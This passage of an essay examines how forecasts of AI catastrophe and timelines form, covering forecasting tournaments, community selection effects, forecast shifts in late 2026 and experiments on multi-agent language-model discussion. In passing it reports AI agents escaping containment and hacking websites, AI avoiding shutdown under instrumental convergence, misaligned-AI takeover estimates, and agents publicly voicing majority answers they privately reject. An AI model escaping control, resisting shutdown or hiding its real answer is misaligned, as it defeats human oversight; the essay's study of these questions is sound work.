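The median's success does not show that discussion helped, since averaging works without it. The natural test would be to compare the accuracy of people's first and last forecasts, but Karger says too few people gave both on the short-run questions to tell whether opinions had converged. He calls this a flaw in the project.

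Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) anticipated part of this problem before the tournament started. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, they warned that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow and there are no reliable short-run proxies for long-run outcomes.

### How the question is put

The institute also asked several hundred members of the public for estimates. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' figure and the experts'. When the researchers showed the same people a list of rare events with known probabilities and asked again, the median fell to one in 30 million.

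That is a 600,000-fold reduction, while four months of discussion had changed the AI experts' median by a factor of two. When the researchers removed the smallest probabilities from the list, several people picked the lowest one left, so they may have meant only that the risk was very small. The institute had not tried this on superforecasters or experts when Karger described it. Both groups should be harder to sway, since superforecasters are used to probabilities and many of the experts had already formed a view, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still be large.

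Neither averaging nor discussion can fix a problem like this. If people write 2% to mean "very unlikely", their average will be about 2%, and a discussion in which everyone uses numbers the same way will not reveal the problem. An organiser could ask half the panel for percentages and the other half for odds such as "1 in 500", then compare the answers before the discussion begins.

The wording also matters in the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts repeatedly and collects their forecasts without group discussion. Some questions ask experts to predict what other panellists will say, and people have disagreed about whether the answers can be read as probabilities. For example, a question might ask what share of the panel will eventually describe AI progress as rapid. An expert who is certain that progress will be rapid but expects 30% of colleagues to call it moderate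 would answer 70%. An expert who thinks there is a 70% chance of rapid progress, and expects everyone to recognise it if it comes, would also answer 70%. Only the second answer is the expert's probability of rapid progress.

A panel of this type avoids the pressures of a meeting, though its members still read the same papers and news. If their forecasts change between surveys, persuasion within the panel can't be the reason. The tournament had no record from such a panel, which would have shown how much experts' views were changing anyway between June and October 2022.

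### The missing comparison group

The tournament was designed to take every forecaster through the same four stages, so it had no comparison group. To measure the effect of discussion, the organisers would have had to pick some participants at random, give them the same questions, reading and four months, and have them revise their forecasts alone. If the AI experts in that group had also gone from 6% to 3%, the cause of the drop would have been news or second thoughts, and if they had stayed at 6%, the cause would have been discussion. The adversarial collaboration had no such group either, since the organisers sorted participants by opinion and had all of them work on the disagreement.

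Random assignment within each field would matter because the people who volunteer are unusual. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the risks were not real. He suspects that some of the most worried experts stayed away because they would rather work on reducing the risks than spend 50 hours estimating them. Many of the specialists who did join came from communities already concerned with these risks. Random assignment would make those who talked comparable with those who did not, although the volunteers would still be atypical.

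The expert panel in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues put the probability of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5%. The tournament's AI experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe by the same year at 0.35%. These figures are less contradictory than they look because the Delphi study counted a million deaths as a catastrophe, while the tournament required the deaths of over 10% of humanity, or some 800 million people. The Delphi study also ran several years later. Neither group of experts was asked the other's question, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the gap comes from the difference in method.

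With a comparison group that did not talk, an organiser could soon learn whether discussion makes forecasts of the next two or three years more accurate. For extinction by 2100, the comparison would show only whether discussion changes the forecast. If the panel that talked ended at 3% and the comparison group stayed at 6%, no outcome before the end of the century could show which was closer. Even survival to 2100 would barely distinguish them, since one forecast makes it 97% likely and the other 94%.

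## Like-minded communities and AI risk

Most people who have estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe formed their estimate over years of reading and arguing with others who care about the same question. Few did so on a panel, and no organiser collected their first private estimates. The best-known community of this kind is the AI safety community, made up of researchers, forecasters and writers who work on keeping advanced AI under human control. It overlaps heavily with effective altruism. Critics say its members would believe in the danger whether or not it was real. Members make a similar charge against people who don't worry, that they would dismiss the danger even if it was real.

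### The charge against the worried

In *Objections to Value-Alignment between Effective Altruists* (2020), Carla Zoe Cremer, who worked on existential risk herself, argued that effective altruists prefer colleagues who share their values because agreement saves time. Members of a group that recruits this way tend to share blind spots, and few of them would notice the group's mistakes. This resembles groupthink, but Cremer's argument doesn't depend on Janis's claim that members hide their doubts.

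In a 2023 essay, *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere wrote that he thought the risk was important but distrusted estimates as high as an 80% chance of disaster by 2070, partly because a community chooses which arguments to look for and pass on. If most people who study the question full-time are already worried, they will find more arguments for danger than against it, even if each argument is sound.

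Attendance at effective altruism meetups is a rough measure of this community's reach among experts. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 42% of the specialists had attended one, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

Groupthink is the weakest part of the charge, because members of the community often disagree in public. In 2021 Rob Bensinger asked people working on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the future would lose most of its value because humanity did too little technical safety research. The 44 answers had a median of 20% and ran from under 1% to over 90%. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* calls society massively underprepared for powerful AI but considers Anthropic's forecast very unlikely to come true.

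Some members also check their own forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, published *AI 2027* in 2025, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Estimates of when powerful AI will arrive, which forecasters call timelines, have also moved in both directions, whereas polarization alone would have kept them moving in one. *Monday AI Radar 13* describes exuberance in early 2025, much longer timelines by the middle of the year, and then renewed exuberance.

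These replies show that the community can correct itself about the speed of AI progress. But Sempere's complaint was about the chance of disaster, and nobody has a record of outcomes to check those estimates against.

### The charge against the unworried

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) accuses sceptics of never letting evidence count. He recalls that 20 years ago even his most sceptical academic colleagues would have agreed that it was time to panic if AI agents escaped containment and conspired to hack websites, and AI then solved major mathematical problems, even the Millennium Prize Problems. All this has now happened, he says, yet some people claim that they never doubted the latest achievement, and then name another that would change their minds.

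People can have honest reasons for moving a threshold. Someone might have assumed that only an AI with its own goals could solve a Millennium Prize problem, then learned they were wrong when an AI without such goals solved one. But if they had said that such a solution would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 20%, they should either raise it or explain why they haven't.

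Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the 18 months of progress that followed. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and only the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism, so he belongs to the community that the sceptics criticise.

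Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, for example, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd himself expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year. His forecast was higher than most, but AI had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve something like a Millennium problem in about 2054, but it did so in September 2026.

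These errors are not all independent, because anyone who underestimated the general speed of progress would have missed most of the questions. Most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, sceptics tend to expect gradual change and to think the world is resilient. Events of the past 18 months are evidence against the first belief, but they have tested the second much less.

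Critics accuse AI company staff of believing whatever lets them keep their jobs. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, says he did this himself. In *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, Bengio (2026) writes that he spent years treating catastrophe as a remote problem that others would fix, because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, key colleagues who were staying publicly endorsed his warning. Staff could cite this in their defence, but it shows only that people can admit a danger and keep working on it. They may still be using motivated reasoning about whether their own work helps.

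### Three ways to arrive at the same number

All these charges assume that a community's shared opinion comes from the wrong source. The main possible sources are selection (people join because they already hold the opinion), common evidence (they have seen the same facts) and social influence (they have moved towards one another's views).

Selection can produce a large gap between a community's average estimate and the field's without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 100 of 1,000 researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, and the other 900 put it at 2%. The average is 3.8%. If 30% of the worried researchers join a safety community and 1% of the others do, the community has 39 members and an average estimate of about 16%. An outsider who hears 30 of them say "20%" learns very little, because most people who disagreed never joined.

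The three explanations predict different things, though in practice they probably all operate at once.

| | Selection | Common evidence | Social influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | Hold the view before they join | Hold it once they know the evidence, whether or not they join | Move towards it after they join |
| Important news | Changes who joins | Moves members and informed outsiders alike | Moves members most after prominent members react |
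| The news proves wrong | Existing members stay put | Views move back | Views move back only if prominent members' views do |
| People who leave | Keep the view | Keep the view | Drift towards their new colleagues |

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two clusters. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other as an agent that people may not be able to control. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being shut down.

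The least worried experts knew the fewest such concepts, which fits social influence as well as the other two explanations, since colleagues can pass on both the vocabulary and the worry. Field surveyed each person only once, so the data can't show whether the concepts or the worry came first. A researcher could test whether learning the concepts affects worry by teaching them to a random half of the experts who don't know them and comparing the two halves' estimates a few months later.

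People who know each other's arguments can still disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists public estimates from 0% for Yann LeCun, through about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky. LeCun once worked in Hinton's laboratory, and each has known the other's views for years.

The organisers of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration recruited its 11 "concerned" participants for their views, so the group is a case of pure selection. The participants' 25% estimate therefore describes what worried people believe and does not measure how many people are worried. Dozens of hours with sceptics changed their views little, but they still belonged to their old communities.

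Another comparison is between groups with roughly equal forecasting skill. In 2022, 13 members of Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming that no other catastrophe came first. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%. The questions differ, since a takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity, but probably not by enough to explain a twelvefold gap. Several members of Samotsvety had close ties to effective altruism. They may also have spent longer on the question, so the gap could reflect either the influence of that community or the extra time.

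### The forecasts of November 2026

On November 5, 2026, METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, after 11 weeks of studying internal data and interviewing staff. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR estimated that the models' combined score on a set of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from using AI in the research.

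Five days later the AI Futures Project changed its forecast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, name METR's assessment as the biggest single reason. They put the speed-up due to AI at 1.7 times, which is roughly what METR's two central figures imply:

*1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72*

Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their forecasts had given under a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had barely changed. Even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. A company has such a researcher when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Now all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately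 slowed down.

Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported on November 19 that Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for global catastrophes, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Six days earlier, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) said he now expected superintelligence by 2030, though earlier in the year he would have put it most of a decade away.

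Selection doesn't explain these shifts, because the same people held different views a few months earlier. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel recalls spending a year and a half arguing that AI's weak ability to learn on the job limited its usefulness.

Shared evidence explains much of the shift toward shorter timelines. Patel also cites METR's assessment, OpenAI's figures on its researchers' use of AI agents, and AI's sudden success in mathematics. He reports Anthropic's claim that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. If these figures are right, people who had expected slower progress should have shortened their timelines.

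The forecasters' agreement adds little to the evidence. If Patel and the AI Futures Project both moved because of METR's assessment, their shifts count as one piece of evidence that two readers found convincing. The AI Futures Project's own methods also share sources. They mostly give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028, but they draw on METR's estimates, Anthropic's own figures and staff members' reports of how much AI helps them, so an error in one source could affect several methods.

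The forecasters were also in close contact. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for working with him on significant parts of the essay, and says he had been debating the question for months. Sempere, who founded Sentinel, and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project were early members of Samotsvety. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an earlier AI Futures Project forecast, described their own dates by whether they were closer to Lifland's or Kokotajlo's. After checking the numbers, the commenter corrected the comparison and admitted that their views were not very stable. This evidence makes influence a real possibility, but it does not show that anyone deferred to a friend.

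Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, did not follow the others. In a discussion with Kokotajlo on November 27, hosted by Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he kept his median forecast of 2040 for full automation, mainly because he doubted that better AI researchers could produce many years of progress from a fixed supply of computing power. METR's assessment does little to resolve that doubt, since it measures a speed-up while computing power was still growing.

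The medians of Erdil (2040) and Kokotajlo (2027) exaggerate how much they disagree. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. A forecaster who gives 20% and expects slow progress after 2029 can easily have a median of 2040. Both agreed that the difference in probability was not huge and that the world needed a plan in either case.

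### Records that would tell evidence from influence

The best record would be a dated private forecast from each person just before November 5, another after reading METR's assessment, and a third after seeing what other forecasters had concluded. The AI Futures Project publishes dated forecasts that come close to the first, including one for Kokotajlo from August 16. The second and third are probably lost for anyone who read the assessment and their friends' reactions on the same day.

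An experiment could help separate the effect of METR's assessment from the effect of the AI Futures Project's new dates. An organiser could give the assessment to forecasters who had not followed the story, and also show a random half of them the project's new dates, but not its reasoning. If those who saw only the assessment moved their forecasts from 2031 to 2029, and the others moved theirs to 2028, the dates alone would account for one year of the shift. That year might still be reasonable, since the opinions of people who study the subject are evidence too. But it would be a mistake for the project to treat the second group's agreement as independent support.

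The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a natural comparison because its members don't discuss their answers. If their forecast dates moved earlier between the surveys before and after November 5 by as much as the close-knit forecasters' dates did, shared evidence would be a more likely explanation than discussion.

Forecasters could also write down now what would make them return to their earlier forecasts. When METR recalculated its estimate with other assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, with the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be a speed-up of only 1.08. If the lower figure proves right, forecasters who changed their dates because of the assessment should move most of the way back. Checking a year later whether they had followed what they wrote would be an easy way to test for social influence.

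METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, but it removed the specific evidence for this from the public version, which makes the conclusion hard to check. Readers have to decide how far to trust METR, and a community that knows and likes its staff will probably trust it more than strangers will.

### Sooner and deadlier

Expecting advanced AI sooner is different from thinking catastrophe is more likely, but the two are easy to confuse. Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo replied that he expects people to lose control to misaligned AIs within a couple of years unless the AI companies slow down substantially, but he doesn't think everyone will probably be dead by then.

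A rough calculation keeps the two apart:

*chance of catastrophe by a date = chance that powerful AI arrives by then × chance that it causes a catastrophe by then if it does*

Suppose a forecaster thinks powerful AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it arrives. If news raises their probability of arrival by 2030 from 20% to 60%, their probability of a catastrophe by 2030 rises from 2% to 6%. If they still give a 90% chance of arrival by 2100, their probability of a catastrophe by 2100 stays at 9%. That 9% should also rise if an early arrival leaves less time to prepare. Lifland and colleagues believe it does, and say companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher.

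Surveys of AI researchers show that beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be can change separately. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, while the median chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction stayed at 5%. Most respondents were not safety researchers, and the surveys did not follow the same people, so they can't show how individuals' views changed. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, also gives separate estimates for timing and risk. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He puts the chance of disaster at 50% if developers press ahead as fast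 as they can.

The November shifts are therefore weak evidence about polarization on catastrophe, because they were shifts in the forecasters' dates. We would need separate records to tell whether the forecasters' estimates of the danger also changed.

### Bengio's call to leave

On October 8, 2026, Bengio asked employees who truly put safety first to leave the frontier AI companies. He argues that safety work inside them is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the claim that a company or country must get to self-improving AI first because its rivals would be worse, and does not expect enough government regulation in time. As an alternative, he offers LawZero, a non-profit he founded that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He says that it and similar groups lack time and people.

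Bengio concedes that there are real reasons for employees to stay, above all their access to information and resources. He is also recruiting, which is a reason to examine his argument as closely as a company's argument for staying, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

If worried people follow his advice, opinion inside the companies will change by the exit mechanism Sunstein described. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, of whom 30 put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and 70 put it at 2%. The average is 7.4%. If ten of the worried researchers leave, the average falls to 6.0%. If they join an outside group of 50 people with an average of 15%, that average rises to 15.8%. The two groups are now further apart, although nobody has changed their mind, and the company has a third fewer worried researchers to voice their concerns in its next internal discussion.

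A public departure can also make those who stay more willing to voice their worry, by showing them that it is common. *AI 185 Preference Cascade* reports that people were already starting to admit openly that they thought AI might kill everyone, and that Coxon's resignation turned this trend into an "avalanche". The company may then have fewer worried staff but hear from more of them, at least for a while. Repeated quiet departures would reduce the number of worried staff without encouraging the rest to speak up.

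How much the company loses also depends on what its worried staff were doing. Bengio quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and kept their heads down. If that is typical, they weren't restraining anyone and little is lost by following Bengio's advice, but a great deal could be lost if some of them were winning arguments about when to delay a model. People outside the companies can't easily tell which is the case, and the staff who can are using that judgment to decide whether to stay.

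Some people who leave an AI company can still influence it from outside. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains that he left in late August to join METR because competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. An outside evaluator can publish findings that an employee could not, but it sees only what a company agrees to show it. METR needed Anthropic's cooperation for its 11 weeks of access, and the people who stayed will decide whether to grant it again.

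## Groups of language models as test subjects

Researchers can't rerun November 2026 and show METR's assessment to only half of the forecasters, but they can run a similar experiment with groups of language models. They give each copy of a model, or "agent", its own set of facts, let the agents exchange messages, and record every agent's answer before and after the discussion. They know which agent held which fact, can read every message, and can run the same group again with one thing changed. They can also ask an agent for a private answer halfway through without showing it to the others.

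### Sixty-five hidden profiles

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one of them, four village leaders must choose an evacuation route. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, that a tunnel leads to East Town, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each leader also knows one thing the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, or a fire has stopped the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves North Hill, where the road is still open.

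The researchers adapted five tasks from human experiments, wrote three, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generate 200 candidates. They kept the 57 candidates that at least 80% of GPT-4.1 agents solved with all the facts and at most 20% solved with only their own facts.

Across 15 models, single agents with all the facts were correct 80.7% of the time, but agents that had to pool the facts by talking chose correctly only 30.1% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best after discussion, at 67.1%. A model's accuracy with all the facts did not reliably predict how well its groups would do.

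On three of the tasks, Li and colleagues also tested 96 people in online groups of four, who chatted for 15 minutes.

| Members choosing correctly | People | GPT-4.1 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Own facts, before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Own facts, after discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| All the facts, no discussion | 60.4% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed 54% of the gap between the first and last rows for people and 31% for the agents. Three tasks and one model are too few to establish that people are better at this, and newer models have improved. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026), four copies of Qwen3.8-27B scored 68.8% on all 65 tasks after two rounds of debate, while an agent with all the facts scored 94.2%.

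### More agents and more rounds

Longer discussions did not reliably improve accuracy. GPT-4.1 agents were right 10.8% of the time after five rounds, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20. There were only three tasks, so much of that variation could be chance. Larger groups gained less from discussion, which raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three, 25 points in groups of four, and less than one point in groups of seven.

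Part of the decline with group size occurs because larger groups have to share more facts. The instructions for generating tasks gave each member one hidden fact and required the answer to depend on all of them, so a group of seven must share seven facts. If each agent independently mentions its fact with probability *p*, the group shares all *n* facts with probability *pⁿ*. At *p* = 0.7, that is 34% for three agents, 24% for four and 8% for seven. The decline therefore doesn't show that adding a member harms a group when the task requires no additional facts.

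Li and colleagues then made every agent state all its facts in its first message. On 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could use the facts once they were shared, but had not been bringing them up. Simply telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything worked less well, with 46.7% accuracy on the three original tasks.

A gentler procedure resembles the advice to human groups to discuss facts before preferences. For two rounds, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then weighed the evidence and voted. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 80.0%, a much larger gain than Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt's students made with similar advice.

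Telling one of four agents to argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%. The same instruction cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%.

Choosing who speaks next may work better than adding speakers. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, used a program that tracks the agents' stated probabilities and picks the next speaker. It picks the agent that disagrees most when the group is confident on little evidence, and the one that has spoken least when the discussion is repeating itself. Across 12 models, this improved accuracy over a fixed speaking order on tasks like HiddenBench's.

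### Passing on facts or conclusions

A discussion uses more computation than a single answer, so He and colleagues compared each group with as many independent agents as could be run with the same computation. On six benchmarks where every agent had the same information, debate and two other discussion methods never beat a majority vote of those independent agents. On HiddenBench, where the facts were split among the agents, the result depended on what the agents exchanged.

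| What four Qwen3.8-27B agents exchanged | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Free messages on a common board | 36.9% |
| Answers and reasons, two rounds | 68.8% |
| Answers and reasons, three rounds, with a hint that the facts were split | 84.1% |
| All their facts, with comments | 88.1% |
| Their own facts, word for word | 95.9% |

Copying out the facts also took less compute than the two-round debate. In the debates, agents stated conclusions drawn from part of the evidence, and others adopted them instead of asking for the facts. Comments attached to the facts sometimes misled even an agent that had all the facts. Copying works so well partly because the researchers had already divided the evidence into short, true statements, which isn't the form an expert's knowledge of how AI systems behave comes in.

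Exchanging probabilities can lose even more information than exchanging arguments. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance of a match, whichever type it knows about. No formula can recover the answer from those two reports, but the agents can find it by sharing what they know. Sobel's example, in which a group must find the product of its members' numbers, has the same structure. On 60 test cases that also involved capacity and temperature, combining probabilities gave 44 correct answers, while sending the facts gave the correct answer in all 60.

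However, when three agents each had an independent reading of the same machine, multiplying their odds and correcting for shared evidence gave the exact answer every time. A panel on AI risk could face either situation. If one expert knows which safeguard a company relies on and another knows which safeguards a new attack defeats, neither has reason to change their estimate until they discuss those details.

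A group can also answer correctly despite pooling its information poorly. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in each group false information about a medical case or a disaster. The groups answered the question correctly 64.7% of the time, but their shared record of the facts scored 43.1%. The answers could be better than the record because the question often didn't depend on the facts the groups had got wrong. Even when all the information was true, splitting it among agents lowered the record's score far more than the accuracy of the answers. This matters for a panel whose report other people will use to answer later questions.

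### The weight of a head count

In HiddenBench the unshared facts always favour the right answer, which makes any method that prioritises rare facts look good. Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, found that a small model chose correctly 91% of the time when given only the unshared facts and 6% of the time when given only the shared facts. They then wrote 60 new scenarios, each in eight versions that used the same sentences but changed who held them. The model had to decide from a short memory of the discussion. Filling that memory with the rarest facts first gave 64.0% accuracy and filling it at random gave 64.5%, so looking for what only one member knows helps only if that information tends to be useful.

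The same experiment isolates a form of the common knowledge effect. Each fact in the memory carried a tag naming the agents that held it. When the shared facts favoured the wrong option, removing or shuffling the tags raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points. In Gigone and Hastie's experiment, widely known facts gained their weight through members' private estimates. Here the deciding model had made no estimate and taken no part in the discussion, so the number of agents named in a tag was enough to give a fact more weight. The number of people who know a fact is evidence when they discovered it separately, but here the researchers had given the agents the shared facts.

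### Going along with the majority

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, asked agents in each round for a public statement and for a separate answer that no other agent would see. They summarise a group's behaviour with three rates. The withholding rate, *c*, is how often an agent that disagreed with the majority states the majority's answer anyway. The internalization rate, *a*, is how often such an agent also gives that answer in private. The net correction rate, *γ*, is how much more often visible disagreement moves agents towards the right answer than away from it. When almost everyone starts out wrong, each round multiplies the share of agents who are right by

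*1 − c × a + (1 − c) × γ*

The right answer spreads if this is above 1, so *c* must be below *γ / (γ + a)*. With *a* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.6, the limit is 55%. The correct minority grows by 16% a round if agents withhold 40% of the time, and shrinks by 17% if they withhold 70%.

In tests of nine models, the gain from discussion shrank as withholding rose above this limit. Agents withheld less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion. Forcing agents to always repeat the majority's answer nearly eliminated the gain. Forbidding them to do so helped only one of the four models tested, since the others already gave the same answers in public and in private. Turning off reasoning before answering increased the gain, because agents then kept their own private answers more often.

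The measure of withholding counts any agent that disagreed in one round and stated the majority's answer in the next, even if a good clue had persuaded it. Such an agent would count as both withholding and internalizing.

Researchers can also check a model's internal representations for disagreement it doesn't voice, which historians of the Bay of Pigs could not do with Schlesinger's colleagues. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that agents that give in to a majority often still represent their original premise internally. In one small model, among 49 agents that gave in every round, the measure of this internal representation fell from 0.86 in the first round to 0.54 in the third. Reading these hidden answers did not reliably make the groups' decisions more accurate.

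### A group that did not polarize

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, tested group polarization directly, with a design based on Moscovici and Zavalloni's. They gave four agents opinions of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3 and had them talk until they agreed. Polarization would have raised the average opinion above its starting point of 1.5, but over 24 runs with three models it fell by 0.09.

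The researchers then added a sentence to every agent's profile, for example that the agent found it easier to agree with an argument it had not heard before. Four such sentences should have increased polarization, but none reliably did. Telling agents to say what they really thought made discussions two and a half times as long, but opinions stayed near the middle.

Persuasive arguments theory may explain this null result. Copies of one model can draw on the same stock of arguments, so discussion gives them few new ones. A better test would give each agent different arguments, as HiddenBench gives each agent different facts.

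Other simulations have produced different patterns. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) cites work in which networked agents formed echo chambers, though "polarization" in that work means camps moving apart. In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (2023), Chuang, Suresh and colleagues had agents play Democrats and Republicans. The agents showed partisan bias but became more accurate through deliberation, as people do.

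### From agents to people

In any group, only one member can mention an unshared fact, whether that member is a physician or a language model. Two reports of 50% about the connectors are also equally useless from people and from models. But people and models may respond to other members differently.

In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) used groups of language-model agents to replay 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent started from a real participant's first answer. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51.1% of the human groups ended in full agreement, while the matching agent groups did so 85.2% of the time, or 95.6% when the model reasoned before answering. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and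 "lantern", 74.0% of the reasoning groups agreed on a wrong answer. On the original puzzle, reasoning agents reached full agreement in 91% of groups even when they could not see one another's messages. Agreement among copies of a model is therefore weak evidence that their answer is right or that discussion persuaded them.

Agents also seem less steady than people. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) reports that agents' revisions follow their peers' answers more closely than people's do. In the coordination game of *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), 19% of people in large groups never changed their response after the first round, but no language model in any group did the same. Turner and Smaldino's explanation of polarization relies on stubborn members, so such agents would be poor subjects for testing it.

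The effect of status is harder to judge. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, found that a deciding agent became less accurate when more agents opposed it, when its peers were more capable and when their arguments were longer. The agent seems to defer to its peers, though it has no job or reputation to lose. It risks nothing by following an instruction to be honest, but the same instruction may do little for an employee who is worried about a promotion. Imel and colleagues cite one remedy that has been less effective with people. In a 2025 experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, an AI facilitator got human groups to share more information but did not improve their decisions.

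### When the forecasters are models

These results also matter for AI systems themselves, which already produce forecasts. The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments for them. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) asked groups of three models 202 yes-or-no questions from one of these tournaments. Each model gave a probability, read the others' probabilities and reasons, and then gave a second one. The group's forecast was the median, so comparing the medians before and after the exchange shows what the exchange added to a simple combination of independent forecasts.

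The researchers scored forecasts by log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so lower is better.

| Group of three | Before exchange | After exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 |
| Copies of one model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 |

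Only the first change was statistically significant (p = 0.017), and it would not be after correcting for the four tests. It is also small, equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the true outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. Still, the groups made up of three copies of one model had the same chance to reconsider and did not improve, so a second look alone probably does not explain the gain. The mixed groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose mistakes presumably differ more than those of three copies of one model.

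The experiment could not show whether discussion helps models pool facts, because models given background information summarised from Metaculus comments forecast no better than models without it.

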